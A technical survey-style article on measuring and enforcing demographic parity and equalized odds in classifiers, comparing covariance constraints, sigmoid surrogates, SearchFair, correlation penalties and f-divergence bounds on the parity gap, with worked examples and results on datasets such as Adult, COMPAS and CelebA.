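On the Adult data, unconstrained logistic regression predicted a high income for 26% of men and 8% of women. On a dataset of bank customers, it predicted that 6% of customers aged 25 to 60 would open a term deposit, compared with 25% of younger or older customers. Tightening the covariance constraint steadily reduced both gaps, on the training data and on new people, and a gap of zero corresponded to a covariance of roughly zero.

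On the Adult data, the covariance constraint did less well than choosing a separate threshold for each group. When both methods could use sex in the decision, the constrained classifier had an accuracy of 0.839 and a parity gap of 0.09, half the original gap. Separate thresholds gave a gap of 0.01 at an accuracy of 0.828, or a gap of 0.07 at an accuracy of 0.840. On the bank data, the two methods were nearly equal. Separate thresholds require the decision-maker to know each person's group and treat otherwise identical people differently, which discrimination law may forbid. The covariance constraint can avoid this because it needs the sensitive attribute only during training.

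On the bank data, the constrained classifiers closed the gap entirely by making fewer positive predictions for younger and older customers, which reduced accuracy less than making more for the other group. Raising one group's rate satisfies the constraint no better than lowering the other's.

On COMPAS, the unconstrained classifier had a false positive rate of 0.35 for Black defendants and 0.17 for white defendants, and false negative rates of 0.32 and 0.61. Applying the error-rate version of the constraint to both rates brought the differences between the groups to 0.02 and 0.03 in absolute value, while accuracy fell only from 0.664 to 0.654. This classifier used race as an input. On records of police stops in New York, accuracy fell from 0.751 to 0.726 when the classifier used race as an input and to 0.642 when it did not, for broadly similar reductions in the gaps.

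### Zero covariance with unequal decisions

Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that the covariance is only a proxy, and construct a small case in which it fails. Ten men and six women have these distances from the boundary:

| Distance d | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |

The average distance is 0 for both men and women, so the covariance is zero and the constraint holds even with c = 0. But the classifier approves half of the men and only one woman in six, a parity gap of 0.33. One woman far above the boundary offsets five just below it. If her distance were 11, the women's average would be 1, and the covariance would indicate that women were favored even though their approval rate would still be a third of the men's.

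Another problem is that changing the intercept can change the gap in approval rates without changing the covariance. Suppose the lender becomes stricter and subtracts 2 from every distance. Now it approves no men and the same one woman. If it adds 2 instead, it approves everyone and the gap disappears. The covariance is zero in both cases, as it was with the original distances.

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, prove in general that shifting the decision boundary leaves the covariance unchanged. Adding b to every distance adds b × (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − s̄) to the covariance, which is zero because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The same argument applies to Donini and colleagues' relaxation. The constraint can therefore rotate the boundary but has no direct influence on how far it is shifted, even though shifting it can create or remove a large parity gap. Olfat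 and Aswani had also noted that the threshold drops out.

In the example with 16 people, correcting either fault is enough to reveal the disparity. The covariance computed from the decisions instead of the distances is 0.078 in absolute value, which the two-by-two identity converts to the true gap of 0.33. Comparing more than the averages of the distances also works, because their variance is 1 for the men and 5 for the women, so the two distributions differ.

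Olfat and Aswani take the second route, because they want classifiers that are fair at every threshold. They add a constraint that the variances of the two groups' distances be nearly equal. This constraint makes the problem non-convex, and their algorithm, which solves a sequence of convex problems, is only guaranteed to reach a local optimum. Equal averages and variances still don't guarantee parity. Suppose half of the men are at −1 and half at 1, while 80% of the women are at −0.5 and 20% at 2. Both groups have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, but with a threshold of 0, 50% of the men and 20% of the women are approved.

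### Flexible models

Outliers could be rare enough in real data for the constraint to still work well. Lohaus and colleagues tested this on six datasets: CelebA (predicting whether a person is smiling), Adult, COMPAS, a Dutch census, US communities, and German credit applicants. They compared their own method, SearchFair, with five baselines: Zafar and colleagues' linear constraint, Donini and colleagues' linear constraint, a method by Cotter and colleagues that works with the non-convex problem directly, an unconstrained classifier, and a constant classifier that gives everyone the same decision.

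Lohaus and colleagues ran every method except the constant one with a linear kernel, which gives a straight boundary, and with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which allows a highly curved boundary. They set the constraints to zero, chose the remaining settings for accuracy alone and repeated everything ten times. The table gives the average parity gap on new people.

| Dataset | Linear, no constraint | Linear, covariance constraint | RBF, no constraint | RBF, covariance constraint |
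| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Adult | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dutch census | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| COMPAS | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Communities | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| German credit | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

With a linear kernel, the constraint removed most of the gap on four datasets, though on Adult it did so by giving almost everyone the same decision. The constraint failed on CelebA. On German credit, the gap was small to begin with and there were only 300 test cases. With the RBF kernel, the constraint left more than half of the gap on every dataset.

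On Adult with the RBF kernel, the constraint reduced the difference between the groups' average distances from 0.52 to 0.02 on people outside the training data, but the parity gap only fell from 0.21 to 0.20. On COMPAS, the difference in average distances was still 0.24 on new people, although training had aimed for zero, so part of the failure there is ordinary overfitting.

Lohaus and colleagues explain the pattern by the model's flexibility. A flexible model can satisfy the constraint by greatly changing the distances of a few people, which changes few decisions and causes little loss of accuracy. This is plausible because their RBF classifiers had up to 1,000 weights, and the constraint is one equation. They also ran an experiment on 1,000 people from Adult, varying both the limit on covariance and the strength of regularization, a penalty that keeps a model simple. The limit affected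 the parity gap only when regularization was strong enough to make the model simpler.

Zafar and colleagues had reported that linear and RBF kernels performed very similarly on Adult and the bank data. The two papers used different features and chose the regularization differently, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

The comparison also put the linear constraints at a disadvantage, because choosing settings for accuracy alone favors complex models. When Lohaus and colleagues instead chose the fairest settings among those with at least 90% of the best accuracy, the linear constraints became about as fair as SearchFair on most datasets, though they still failed on CelebA with a linear kernel. The results improved because this selection measured the gap in actual decisions, which the original procedure never did when choosing settings. Lohaus and colleagues object that it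 is then unclear whether the constraint or the choice of settings produced the fairness. That is a fair scientific objection, but it matters less to a bank that only needs a good classifier.

### Surrogates closer to the decision

A surrogate is a smooth function φ(d) that replaces the yes/no step in training. The covariance constraint uses φ(d) = d. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) defines the surrogate-fairness gap as the true difference in approval rates minus the same difference computed with φ(d). A constraint controls only the difference computed with φ(d), so it can miss the gap. In the example with 16 people, the gap is the entire 0.33 difference in approval rates.

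With φ(d) = d, the surrogate-fairness gap can grow without limit, because each person's contribution grows with their distance from the decision boundary. Yao and colleagues use the term "large-margin points" for people unusually far from the boundary. These made up between 5% and 8% of the test data on Adult and on COMPAS, and under 1% on the bank data. Almost all of them had positive predictions. No small change to the model would alter the decisions for these people, yet each of them can outweigh many people near the boundary.

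The natural remedy is a bounded surrogate. Yao and colleagues use the sigmoid σ(wd) = 1/(1 + e^(−wd)), which rises from 0 to 1 and becomes steeper as w increases. Applied to the 16 people, it gives:

| Surrogate | Men's average minus women's | Slope at distance 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| d | 0 | 1 |
| σ(d) | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| σ(2d) | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| σ(4d) | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| σ(8d) | 0.33 | 0.003 |
| True decision | 0.33 | 0 |

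A steep sigmoid recovers nearly the whole parity gap, because the woman at distance 5 now counts as only one approval. It also responds to the intercept. But training adjusts the weights by following slopes, and at w = 8 the slope for people at distance 1 is almost zero (last column), so training has little to guide it. Sigmoids are also not convex, so training is no longer guaranteed to find the best solution.

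Yao and colleagues also give a bound on the parity gap, but it does not hold for the sigmoid. According to their theorem, the gap is at most ε/2 + γ if the surrogate difference is at most ε and everyone is far enough from the boundary that σ(w|d|) is at least 1 − γ. The proof assumes that the surrogate's value at −d is minus its value at d, but a sigmoid is never negative. In the example with w = 8, ε is 0.333 and γ is 0.0003, so the theorem would limit the gap to 0.167, half its actual size.

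A limit of ε + 2γ holds because the surrogate differs from the decision by at most γ for each person, so the average error in each group is also at most γ. This limit helps only if few people are near the boundary, where the sigmoid is close to one half, but according to Yao and colleagues' plots, most people are near it.

Their experiments used linear classifiers:

| Dataset | No constraint: accuracy, gap | φ(d) = d: accuracy, gap | σ(wd): accuracy, gap |
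| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 0.838, 0.182 | 0.810, 0.060 | 0.805, 0.029 |
| Bank customers | 0.910, 0.192 | 0.892, 0.037 | 0.889, 0.014 |
| COMPAS | 0.666, 0.281 | 0.636, 0.039 | 0.627, 0.030 |

The sigmoid had a smaller average gap on all three datasets and slightly lower accuracy. The evidence is clearest on Adult, where the gap halved. On the other two, the surrogates differed by less than the standard deviation of either result. The sigmoid also had a tuning advantage, because Yao and colleagues chose w by how fair the decisions were on separate validation data. The plain distance already removed most of the gap in every case, which agrees with Lohaus and colleagues' finding that linear constraints work best with simple models.

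Yao and colleagues also proposed the balanced surrogate, which multiplies one group's surrogate values by a factor and updates that factor during training until the surrogate difference matches the true one. This helped a little when the surrogate was the plain distance, reducing the gap on Adult from 0.060 to 0.053, but it was sometimes harmful with the sigmoid, raising the gap on Adult from 0.029 to 0.037.

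### Bounds and binary search

Wu and colleagues (2019) tried to keep the training problem convex while guaranteeing a limit on the parity gap, the difference in approval rates between groups. They constrain a convex upper bound and a concave lower bound on this gap. A formula converts the tolerance on the gap into limits for the two bounds, and any classifier within those limits is certain to meet the tolerance.

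However, such a classifier may not exist. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, Lohaus and colleagues found that the constraints contradicted each other for every tolerance up to 1.13. A parity gap can't exceed 1, so the method could produce a classifier only at tolerances that every classifier would meet.

The bounds are loose. The upper bound replaces the yes/no step with max(0, 1 + d) for approvals in one group and max(0, 1 − d) for refusals in the other, adds the two averages and subtracts 1. If everyone has a distance d of 0.5, the lender approves everyone and the parity gap is zero, but the upper bound is 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.

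SearchFair, the method of Lohaus and colleagues, adds one of these bounds to the training loss with a weight λ. It chooses the bound that penalizes favoring the group that the unconstrained classifier favors. The classifier still favors that group at λ = 0 but usually favors the other at λ = 1, so the method repeatedly halves the interval between these values. At each step, it trains a classifier at the midpoint, computes the parity gap of its decisions and keeps the half in which the sign of the gap changes. It measures fairness by the parity gap rather than by the value of the bound. Ten steps narrow the interval by a factor of about 1,000.

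The search works because, under mild conditions, the gap changes continuously with λ. Regularization gives the training problem a single best solution, which moves gradually as λ changes, so the share of the population on each side of the boundary also changes gradually. If the gap is positive at one end of the search range and negative at the other, it must be zero somewhere between them. In a finite sample, the gap jumps slightly each time a person crosses the boundary, so the search gets close to zero but may not reach it.

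With the RBF kernel, the results on new people were:

| Dataset | Covariance constraint: gap, error | SearchFair: gap, error | Constant classifier: error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | 0.17, 0.15 | 0.01, 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Adult | 0.20, 0.18 | 0.01, 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Dutch census | 0.13, 0.20 | 0.02, 0.23 | 0.48 |
| COMPAS | 0.12, 0.35 | 0.07, 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Communities | 0.45, 0.20 | 0.02, 0.32 | 0.34 |
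| German credit | 0.06, 0.25 | 0.05, 0.25 | 0.29 |

SearchFair clearly succeeds on CelebA and the Dutch census, where it nearly eliminates the gap while adding 2 or 3 percentage points of error. On Adult, its error rate is the same as a classifier that ignores its inputs, and on the communities data it does only slightly better than such a classifier. The guarantee covers only parity, so a useless classifier can satisfy it. Cotter and colleagues' method has no such guarantee but reached similarly small gaps on most of these datasets.

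CelebA also gives the clearest evidence that average distances can mislead. With a linear kernel, the covariance constraint left a difference in average distance of only 0.02 but a parity gap of 0.21. SearchFair had a difference of 0.42 and a parity gap of 0.02. An auditor who ranked the two classifiers by covariance would have chosen the one with the larger parity gap.

SearchFair also has practical drawbacks. It needs a new training run at each step of its search, and its single weight λ is designed for two groups. Like separate thresholds, it corrects the gap at only one threshold, so a lender that later changes its threshold has to run the search again.

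### A correlation penalty in production

Despite these failures, simple penalties have the practical advantage of being easy to train with. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a production system at Google that predicts whether an item breaks a product policy and takes action against items that score above a threshold. Mistaken action was 5.3 times as common for items from one sensitive group as for items from everyone else, and 2.18 times as common for a second group. Only a few users had shared their demographic information, so the system could not use it when making predictions, which ruled out separate thresholds for each group.

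Beutel and colleagues first tried adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to predict the group from the classifier's output and the classifier is trained to prevent this. It brought significant improvements, but they found it sometimes unstable and difficult to train well. They then added the absolute correlation between prediction and group membership to the training loss. They don't claim that this penalty is optimal in theory, but they report that it improved their fairness metrics significantly and stably.

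Correlation avoids one weakness of the covariance constraint, since shrinking all the scores leaves it unchanged. It shares the others, because it still uses the score instead of the decision and captures only linear dependence. It worked well enough for Beutel and colleagues, but it is hard to say how well because they removed the numbers from their charts' axes to protect sensitive measurements.

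Their evaluation is more reassuring than the penalty itself, because they judged the model by its false positive rates at the operating threshold, comparing items that human reviewers had rated as similarly close to a violation. They would have seen if the penalty had reduced the correlation without reducing unfair mistakes.

### Checking the decisions

Anyone who trains with a covariance constraint can make the same kind of check by applying the final classifier, with its intended threshold, to new people and computing the parity gap. The gap doesn't depend on distances from the decision boundary, so outliers and the scale of the weights cannot distort it. With two groups, it also captures any dependence between group and decision, including nonlinear dependence.

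The measured gap is reliable only when both groups have enough people. Yao and colleagues show that its standard error is at most ½√(1/N₁ + 1/N₀), where N₁ and N₀ are the group sizes. With 1,000 people in each group, this bound is about 0.02. With 1,900 in one and 100 in the other, it is about 0.05, which is too large to distinguish a gap of 0.05 from no gap.

If the gap is too large, the difference in average distance among the same people helps to locate the cause:

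- If it is far from zero, the constraint held in training but failed on new people. A simpler model or more data may help.
- If it is close to zero, the constraint did all it could, and tightening it further is pointless. For a single fixed threshold, the remedy is to train on something closer to the decision, such as a steep sigmoid, or to search for a zero gap directly.
- If the organization will use several thresholds, or the score itself, it needs a measure that compares the groups' whole score distributions.

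## How f-divergences turn a small number into a guarantee

An f-divergence compares two whole distributions, so it can detect differences even when the averages are equal. It is also useful when dependence is small but not zero, because its value bounds the parity gap of any decision based on the score. The bound can be tight or too loose to be useful, depending mainly on the size of the smallest group.

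### Definition

Let P and Q be two distributions over the same outputs. The ratio P(r)/Q(r) is 1 when output r is equally likely under both and 2 when it is twice as likely under P. An f-divergence applies a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to this ratio and averages the result under Q:

D_f(P ‖ Q) = Σᵣ Q(r) f(P(r)/Q(r)).

For continuous scores, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. Different choices of f give different divergences:

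| Divergence | f(t) | Largest possible value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation | ½ abs(t − 1) | 1 |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | t ln t | none |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | none |
| Squared Hellinger | ½(√t − 1)² | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½[t ln t − (t + 1) ln((t + 1)/2)] | ln 2, or 0.69 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of two KL divergences, one from P and one from Q, to their midpoint (P + Q)/2.

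Values from different papers may not be comparable, because their definitions can differ by a constant factor. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) defines Jensen–Shannon as above but lists an f without the ½, which gives twice the value. *f-FERM* (Baharlouei, Patel and Razaviyayn, 2023) leaves the ½ out of squared Hellinger. Adding a multiple of t − 1 to f, however, doesn't change the divergence, because that term averages to zero, so t² − 1 also gives chi-squared.

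An f-divergence is never negative, because the ratio has an average of 1 under Q, and the average of a convex function f is at least f of the average, which is f(1) = 0. A divergence of zero implies that P and Q are the same only if f is also strictly convex at 1, meaning that its graph bends or has a corner there. For example, f(t) = max(0, t − 2) is convex and f(1) = 0, but its divergence is zero whenever no output is more than twice as likely under P as under Q. All five functions in the table are strictly convex at 1. Zhong and Tandon omit this condition from their definition, but the divergences they name satisfy it.

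### Which distributions to compare

One option is to compare the groups' score distributions, P₁ and P₀, with each other. Zhong and Tandon do this, and with more than two groups they add up the divergences over all pairs.

The other option is to compare the joint distribution of the score r and sensitive attribute s with the product of their marginals, which is what the joint distribution would be if the two were independent. With KL, this gives the mutual information I. Since P(r, s)/(P(r)P(s)) = P(r | s)/P(r), any f-divergence between the joint distribution and the product is also the average, weighted by group size, of the divergence between each group's score distribution and the pooled one.

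Both comparisons give zero exactly when the score is independent of the attribute, but otherwise their values differ. In example A, two groups of equal size had the same average score and therefore zero covariance. Its divergences are:

| Divergence | Between groups A and B | Joint versus product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| KL | infinite | 0.37 nats (0.54 bits) |
| Chi-squared | infinite | 5/9 |
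| Squared Hellinger | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.37 nats | 0.12 nats |

We can check the chi-squared value by pooling the groups, so that the scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 have shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Group A's shares differ from these by 1/6, 1/3 and 1/6. Squaring each difference, dividing by the pooled share and adding the results gives 1/18 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 5/9. Group B gives the same total.

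KL and chi-squared between the groups are infinite because nobody in group B scores 0.6 and nobody in group A scores 0.9. This can easily happen with real scores, especially when a group is small. The joint-to-product versions stay finite for any finite number of groups, because each group is part of the pool. The joint-to-product chi-squared can't exceed the number of groups minus one. Total variation, squared Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon are always finite.

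For two groups of equal size, mutual information equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them. If the sizes are unequal, it equals a weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is still an f-divergence, but with an f that depends on the group sizes. So for two groups, Zhong and Tandon are right to call mutual information a special case of their framework. With three or more, their sum over pairs of groups generally differs from mutual information.

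### Earlier work with f-divergences

Fairness researchers were using f-divergences before Zafar and colleagues published the covariance constraint. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, added an estimate of the mutual information between prediction and sensitive attribute to the training loss of a logistic regression. Fukuchi and Sakuma (2015), in *Fairness-Aware Learning with Restriction of Universal Dependency using f-Divergences*, extended the idea to f-divergences in general. They restricted training to classifiers whose estimated divergence was below a limit, and bounded how much dependence could remain in predictions for people outside the training data.

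Kamishima and colleagues penalized mutual information before Baharlouei and colleagues published their list of divergences, and Fukuchi and Sakuma name total variation, Hellinger, chi-squared and KL. Baharlouei and colleagues nonetheless write that, to the best of their knowledge, every divergence on their list except chi-squared was new to this literature. Fukuchi and Sakuma put the product first and the joint distribution second, so their formulas for f look different. For instance, their chi-squared has f(u) = (u − 1)²/u but is the same divergence as the one above.

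### The data-processing inequality

Suppose someone computes a new output from the score, using no other information about the person. By the data-processing inequality, no f-divergence can be larger for the new output than for the score. This holds whether the divergence compares the distributions of two groups or compares the joint distribution of the output and the sensitive attribute with the product of their marginals.

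The proof needs only convexity. If a bank stops distinguishing between two scores, r and r′, the ratio for the merged score is [P(r) + P(r′)]/[Q(r) + Q(r′)], which is an average of the two original ratios. Because f is convex, its value at that average is no larger than the average of its values at the two original ratios, so the merged score contributes no more to the divergence than the separate scores did. A threshold merges all the scores above it into one group and all the scores below it into another, so it can't increase the divergence. Randomness, such as a lottery among borderline applicants, can't increase it either. Zhao and Gordon take the general theorem from Liese and Vajda.

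Covariance has no such property, as example A shows. The chi-squared and mutual information values below compare joint and product.

| Output | Covariance with group, absolute | Total variation between groups | Chi-squared | Mutual information, bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The score itself | 0 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Approve above 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Approve above 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
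| Approve only at 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The covariance is zero for the score and rises under each of these decision rules, while each divergence falls or stays the same. The divergence of the score therefore gives an auditor an upper limit that also applies to thresholds chosen later, which the covariance of the score does not.

The inequality also applies to the sensitive attribute, since merging groups can't increase the joint-to-product divergence. A limit on dependence between the score and the combination of sex and race therefore also applies to sex alone and race alone. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) proves the exact version, that if a representation is independent of a set of sensitive attributes, every decision based on it satisfies demographic parity for every subset of them. Limits for each attribute separately don't guarantee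 a limit for the combination. In example C, where approval depended on sex and race together, chi-squared is 0 for each attribute separately and 0.16 for the pair.

The guarantee covers only decisions based on the score alone. If a loan officer also looks at the applicant's address, the final decision can depend on race far more than the score does. This can happen even if the additional information is independent of race, because two variables together can reveal the group when neither does alone, as in the coin-flip example from He and colleagues.

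### From a divergence to a limit on the gap

The data-processing inequality shows that a decision has no more mutual information with the group than the score does. But as Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) point out in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, it doesn't by itself convert that mutual information into a difference in approval rates.

For total variation the conversion is immediate. Total variation is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, and approval is an event. So

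gap ≤ TV,

where TV is the total variation between the groups' score distributions. Some decision rule always reaches this limit, namely the one that approves exactly the scores that are more common in one of the groups. In example A, that rule approves only people who score 0.6, which gives a gap of 2/3.

Mutual information requires Pinsker's inequality, which states that a KL divergence in nats is at least twice the square of the total variation between the same distributions. Let p be the share of applicants with S = 1. The total variation between joint and product is 2p(1 − p) × TV, so I is at least 2[2p(1 − p) × TV]². Since the gap is at most TV, rearranging gives

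gap ≤ √(I/2) / (2p(1 − p)).

Applying Pinsker's inequality within each group gives a better bound. The distance from group 1 to the pooled distribution is (1 − p) × TV, and the distance from group 0 is p × TV. Averaging the two KL divergences by group size shows that I is at least 2p(1 − p) × TV², so

gap ≤ √(I / (2p(1 − p))).

Gupta and colleagues follow the second route, but their published bound is about twice as large as it needs to be. They bound the gap by the sum of absolute differences between the distributions. This sum is twice the total variation, and the total variation alone is enough to bound the gap.

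For chi-squared, start with the decision. By the formula for correlation between a yes/no decision and two groups, the decision's chi-squared is gap² × p(1 − p)/(q(1 − q)), where q is the overall approval rate. The data-processing inequality implies that this is no larger than the score's chi-squared, χ². Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4,

gap ≤ ½ √(χ² / (p(1 − p))).

An auditor who knows the approval rate can keep q(1 − q) in the formula instead of replacing it with 1/4. The resulting limit is smaller when the bank approves very few or nearly all applicants.

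In example A, the limits are 0.67 from total variation, 0.75 from chi-squared and 0.87 from mutual information, while the largest gap at any threshold is 0.33. All three limits are correct, but they are too loose to be much help to a bank that only wants to know about thresholds.

With more than two groups, the same arguments work for any pair. For groups with shares pᵢ and pⱼ, the term 1/(p(1 − p)) becomes 1/pᵢ + 1/pⱼ in the chi-squared bound and in the second mutual-information bound.

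### A small value with a small group

Suppose a lender reports that the mutual information between its scores and group membership is 0.001 nats. The limit on the parity gap then depends on the share of the smaller group:

| Share of smaller group | Limit from Pinsker on joint and product | Limit from Pinsker within each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
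| 1% | 1 (no limit) | 0.22 |

With a minority of 5%, the simpler bound guarantees only that the gap is below about 0.24. The better bound lowers this to 0.10 and can hardly be improved. A lender that approves 50% of the majority and 40% of the minority has a gap of 0.10, and the mutual information between its decisions and the group is 0.00096 nats. Even with so little mutual information, the lender is right at the limit of the four-fifths rule.

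When approval is rare, the same value can occur with a worse disparity. If an employer hires 2% of majority applicants and none of the minority applicants, who make up 5% of the pool, the mutual information between group and hiring decision is 0.00098 nats. The parity gap is only 0.02, so the bound holds even though the employer rejects every minority applicant.

This happens because comparing the joint distribution with the product of the marginals weights each group by its size, as covariance does. Kamishima and colleagues suggest dividing mutual information by the geometric mean of the entropies of prediction and attribute, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, but the lender with approval rates of 50% and 40% still scores only 0.0026.

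Anyone who sets a limit on mutual information should therefore start from the largest gap they will accept. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.05, mutual information must not exceed 2p(1 − p) × 0.05², which is 0.00125 nats for equal groups and 0.00024 nats for a minority of 5%. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) defines approximate parity as mutual information of at most ε, and shows that allowing a nonzero ε can make the output more useful for its task. But the same ε guarantees a tighter limit on the gap when the groups are equal in size than when one is a small minority.

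Comparing the groups directly avoids this weighting. If the KL divergence between two groups' scores is 0.001 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the gap to 0.022, whatever the groups' sizes. For squared Hellinger distance, Zhao and Gordon use the inequality TV ≤ √2 × H, where H is the square root of the divergence, so a value of 0.001 limits the gap to 0.045. This is an advantage of Zhong and Tandon's choice, although the divergence is still hard to estimate from a sample when one group is small.

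Other measures have the same problem with small groups. *FairSplit* (2026) bounds the gap between groups' average outputs by a constant times the square root of HSIC, a measure that adds up squared covariances. By the paper's formula, the constant is 2.8 for two equal groups and 14.9 when one group makes up 5% of the population.

Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, use the chi-squared divergence between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals. They prove that no group's approval rate differs from the overall rate by more than √χ² divided by the share of the smallest group. With χ² = 0.002 and a minority of 5%, their bound allows a difference of 0.89, while the argument above allows only about 0.10. They concede that their bounds are not tight in general but say that this "is not of practical concern".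 That is reasonable for a training penalty, which only has to move the model in the right direction, but the difference between 0.89 and 0.10 is decisive for someone who needs to certify a model.

Guarantees of this kind are still in use. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* relies on Gupta and colleagues' theorem to cover every model someone might later train on a representation. The theorem bounds an increasing function of the gap, so the user has to invert that function to bound the gap itself.

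### When an f-divergence is no stronger than covariance

For a yes/no decision and two groups, an f-divergence gives no information beyond the covariance. The total variation distance between the groups' decision distributions is the parity gap. The total variation distance between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals is twice the absolute covariance, and the chi-squared divergence between them is the squared correlation. The other divergences are also functions of the group sizes and the two approval rates, so an analyst who knows those numbers learns nothing more by computing a divergence.

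With two groups, chi-squared equals the square of the maximal correlation. Lowy and colleagues mistakenly state that it equals the maximal correlation itself. Their claim that chi-squared is always at least as large as the correlation is wrong for the same reason. If approval rates are 2/3 and 1/3 in two equal groups, the correlation is 1/3 and chi-squared is 1/9. An auditor who relied on their claim could take a chi-squared of 0.01 to mean a correlation of at most 0.01, when it might be 0.1.

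Fukuchi and Sakuma include covariance among the measures that f-divergences can represent. This holds for a yes/no decision and two groups, but not for scores, as example A shows.

A less obvious problem affects several training methods. To compute mutual information, Kamishima and colleagues estimate the probability of a positive prediction in each group by averaging the model's predicted probabilities over the group's members. Lowy and colleagues and Baharlouei and colleagues do the same for their divergences. So does *MIFair*, by Monnier, George and colleagues, which more recently extended Kamishima and colleagues' method to combinations of attributes and to predictions with more than two classes.

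With a yes/no label, the penalty therefore depends on the scores only through the groups' average scores. It is zero when those averages are equal, which is also when the covariance is zero. So in example A, all of these penalties would be zero, despite the gap of 1/3 at a threshold of 0.5.

The calculation treats the decision as a lottery in which the bank approves a person who scores 0.6 with probability 0.6. The guarantees are valid for that lottery. But the lottery is one way of processing the score, and the data-processing inequality only guarantees that processing cannot increase the divergence. A small divergence for the lottery therefore puts no useful limit on the gap at a threshold. To get the stronger guarantee, the analyst has to compute the divergence from the distribution of the scores.

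### When an f-divergence is too strict

An f-divergence of the scores can also be large when any realistic decision would treat the groups almost identically. Suppose group A's scores are spread evenly over 0.00, 0.02, ..., 0.98 and group B's over 0.01, 0.03, ..., 0.99. No score occurs in both groups, so total variation is 1, its maximum. If the groups are the same size, mutual information is 1 bit, also its maximum. Yet no threshold produces a gap of more than 0.02 between the groups' selection rates.

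The divergence is high because someone could read a person's group from the last digit of the score. This matters if the bank passes its scores to other companies, which may use them in ways it can't foresee. If the bank only applies a threshold, a penalty on the divergence could reduce accuracy to prevent something that would never happen. An f-divergence ignores how far apart two scores are, so it treats a difference between 0.50 and 0.51 like a difference between 0 and 1.

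### Equalized odds

All of these bounds concern demographic parity. For equalized odds, the analyst must compute the divergence separately among people who would repay and people who would default. Baharlouei and colleagues add one penalty term for each true label, and Monnier and colleagues define a weighted sum of the mutual information within each label. Zhong and Tandon's penalty for equalized odds covers only people whose true label is 1, so it controls differences in true positive rates but not in false positive rates, although their definition of equalized odds requires both.

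The group share p in the bounds then becomes the share among people with a given label. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of applicants, and 60% of the minority would repay, compared with 80% of the majority. The minority then makes up 3.8% of repayers and 9.5% of defaulters. The same mutual information of 0.001 nats limits the gap to 0.12 among repayers and 0.08 among defaulters.

A figure averaged over both labels gives a weaker guarantee, because a rare label has little weight in the average. If 10% of applicants would default, an average of 0.001 nats could mean 0.01 nats among defaulters. With equal groups, that allows a gap of 0.14 among defaulters, compared with 0.04 if their value were 0.001 nats.

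### What parity costs in accuracy

A model may have to make more mistakes to meet a tighter guarantee. Zhao and Gordon prove that under exact parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates (the share of each group whose true label is 1). This is the same bound that applied to the lender with perfect foresight.

The proof starts from the fact that a group's error rate is at least the difference between its approval rate and its base rate. For example, a bank that approves 70% of a group in which 80% would repay must wrongly refuse at least 10% of the group. Under parity, both groups have the same approval rate, and its distances from the two base rates add up to at least the difference between those base rates, so the two error rates do too. No larger bound holds in general. If everyone in one group would repay and everyone in the other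 would default, giving everyone the same decision satisfies parity and produces error rates of 0 and 1, which add up to exactly the difference in base rates.

If parity holds only approximately, the error rates must add up to at least the difference in base rates minus the parity gap. So if the gap is guaranteed to be below 0.05, the error rates must add up to more than the difference in base rates minus 0.05.

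In the Adult data as Zhao and Gordon prepared them, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn more than $50,000. Under exact parity, the error rates for men and women must therefore add up to at least 0.197, so at least one must be 0.098 or more. The theorem's bound does not depend on the size of each group, so a model can satisfy it with a low overall error rate while making many mistakes in a small group.

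Zhao and Gordon also measured how reducing the parity gap affected error, using a neural network and an adversary that tried to infer sex from its internal features. Without the adversary, the gap was 0.189, the two groups' error rates added up to 0.275, and the overall error rate was 0.157. With the adversary's weight set to 5, the gap fell to 0.032, while the sum rose only to 0.295 and the overall error rate to 0.166. At that gap, the theorem's lower bound on the sum is 0.165, far below the actual 0.295, so the theorem explains little of the increase in error in this case. Raising the weight to 50 reduced the gap only slightly further, to 0.028, but increased the overall error rate to 0.201.

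## Choosing a measure for continuous or multiple attributes

An analyst can directly compare a model's outputs across two or three groups, but age and income don't come in groups. Among 10,000 applicants, nearly everyone may have a different income. Treating each income as a group would then leave most groups with one member, making a guarantee that depends on the smallest group's share useless.

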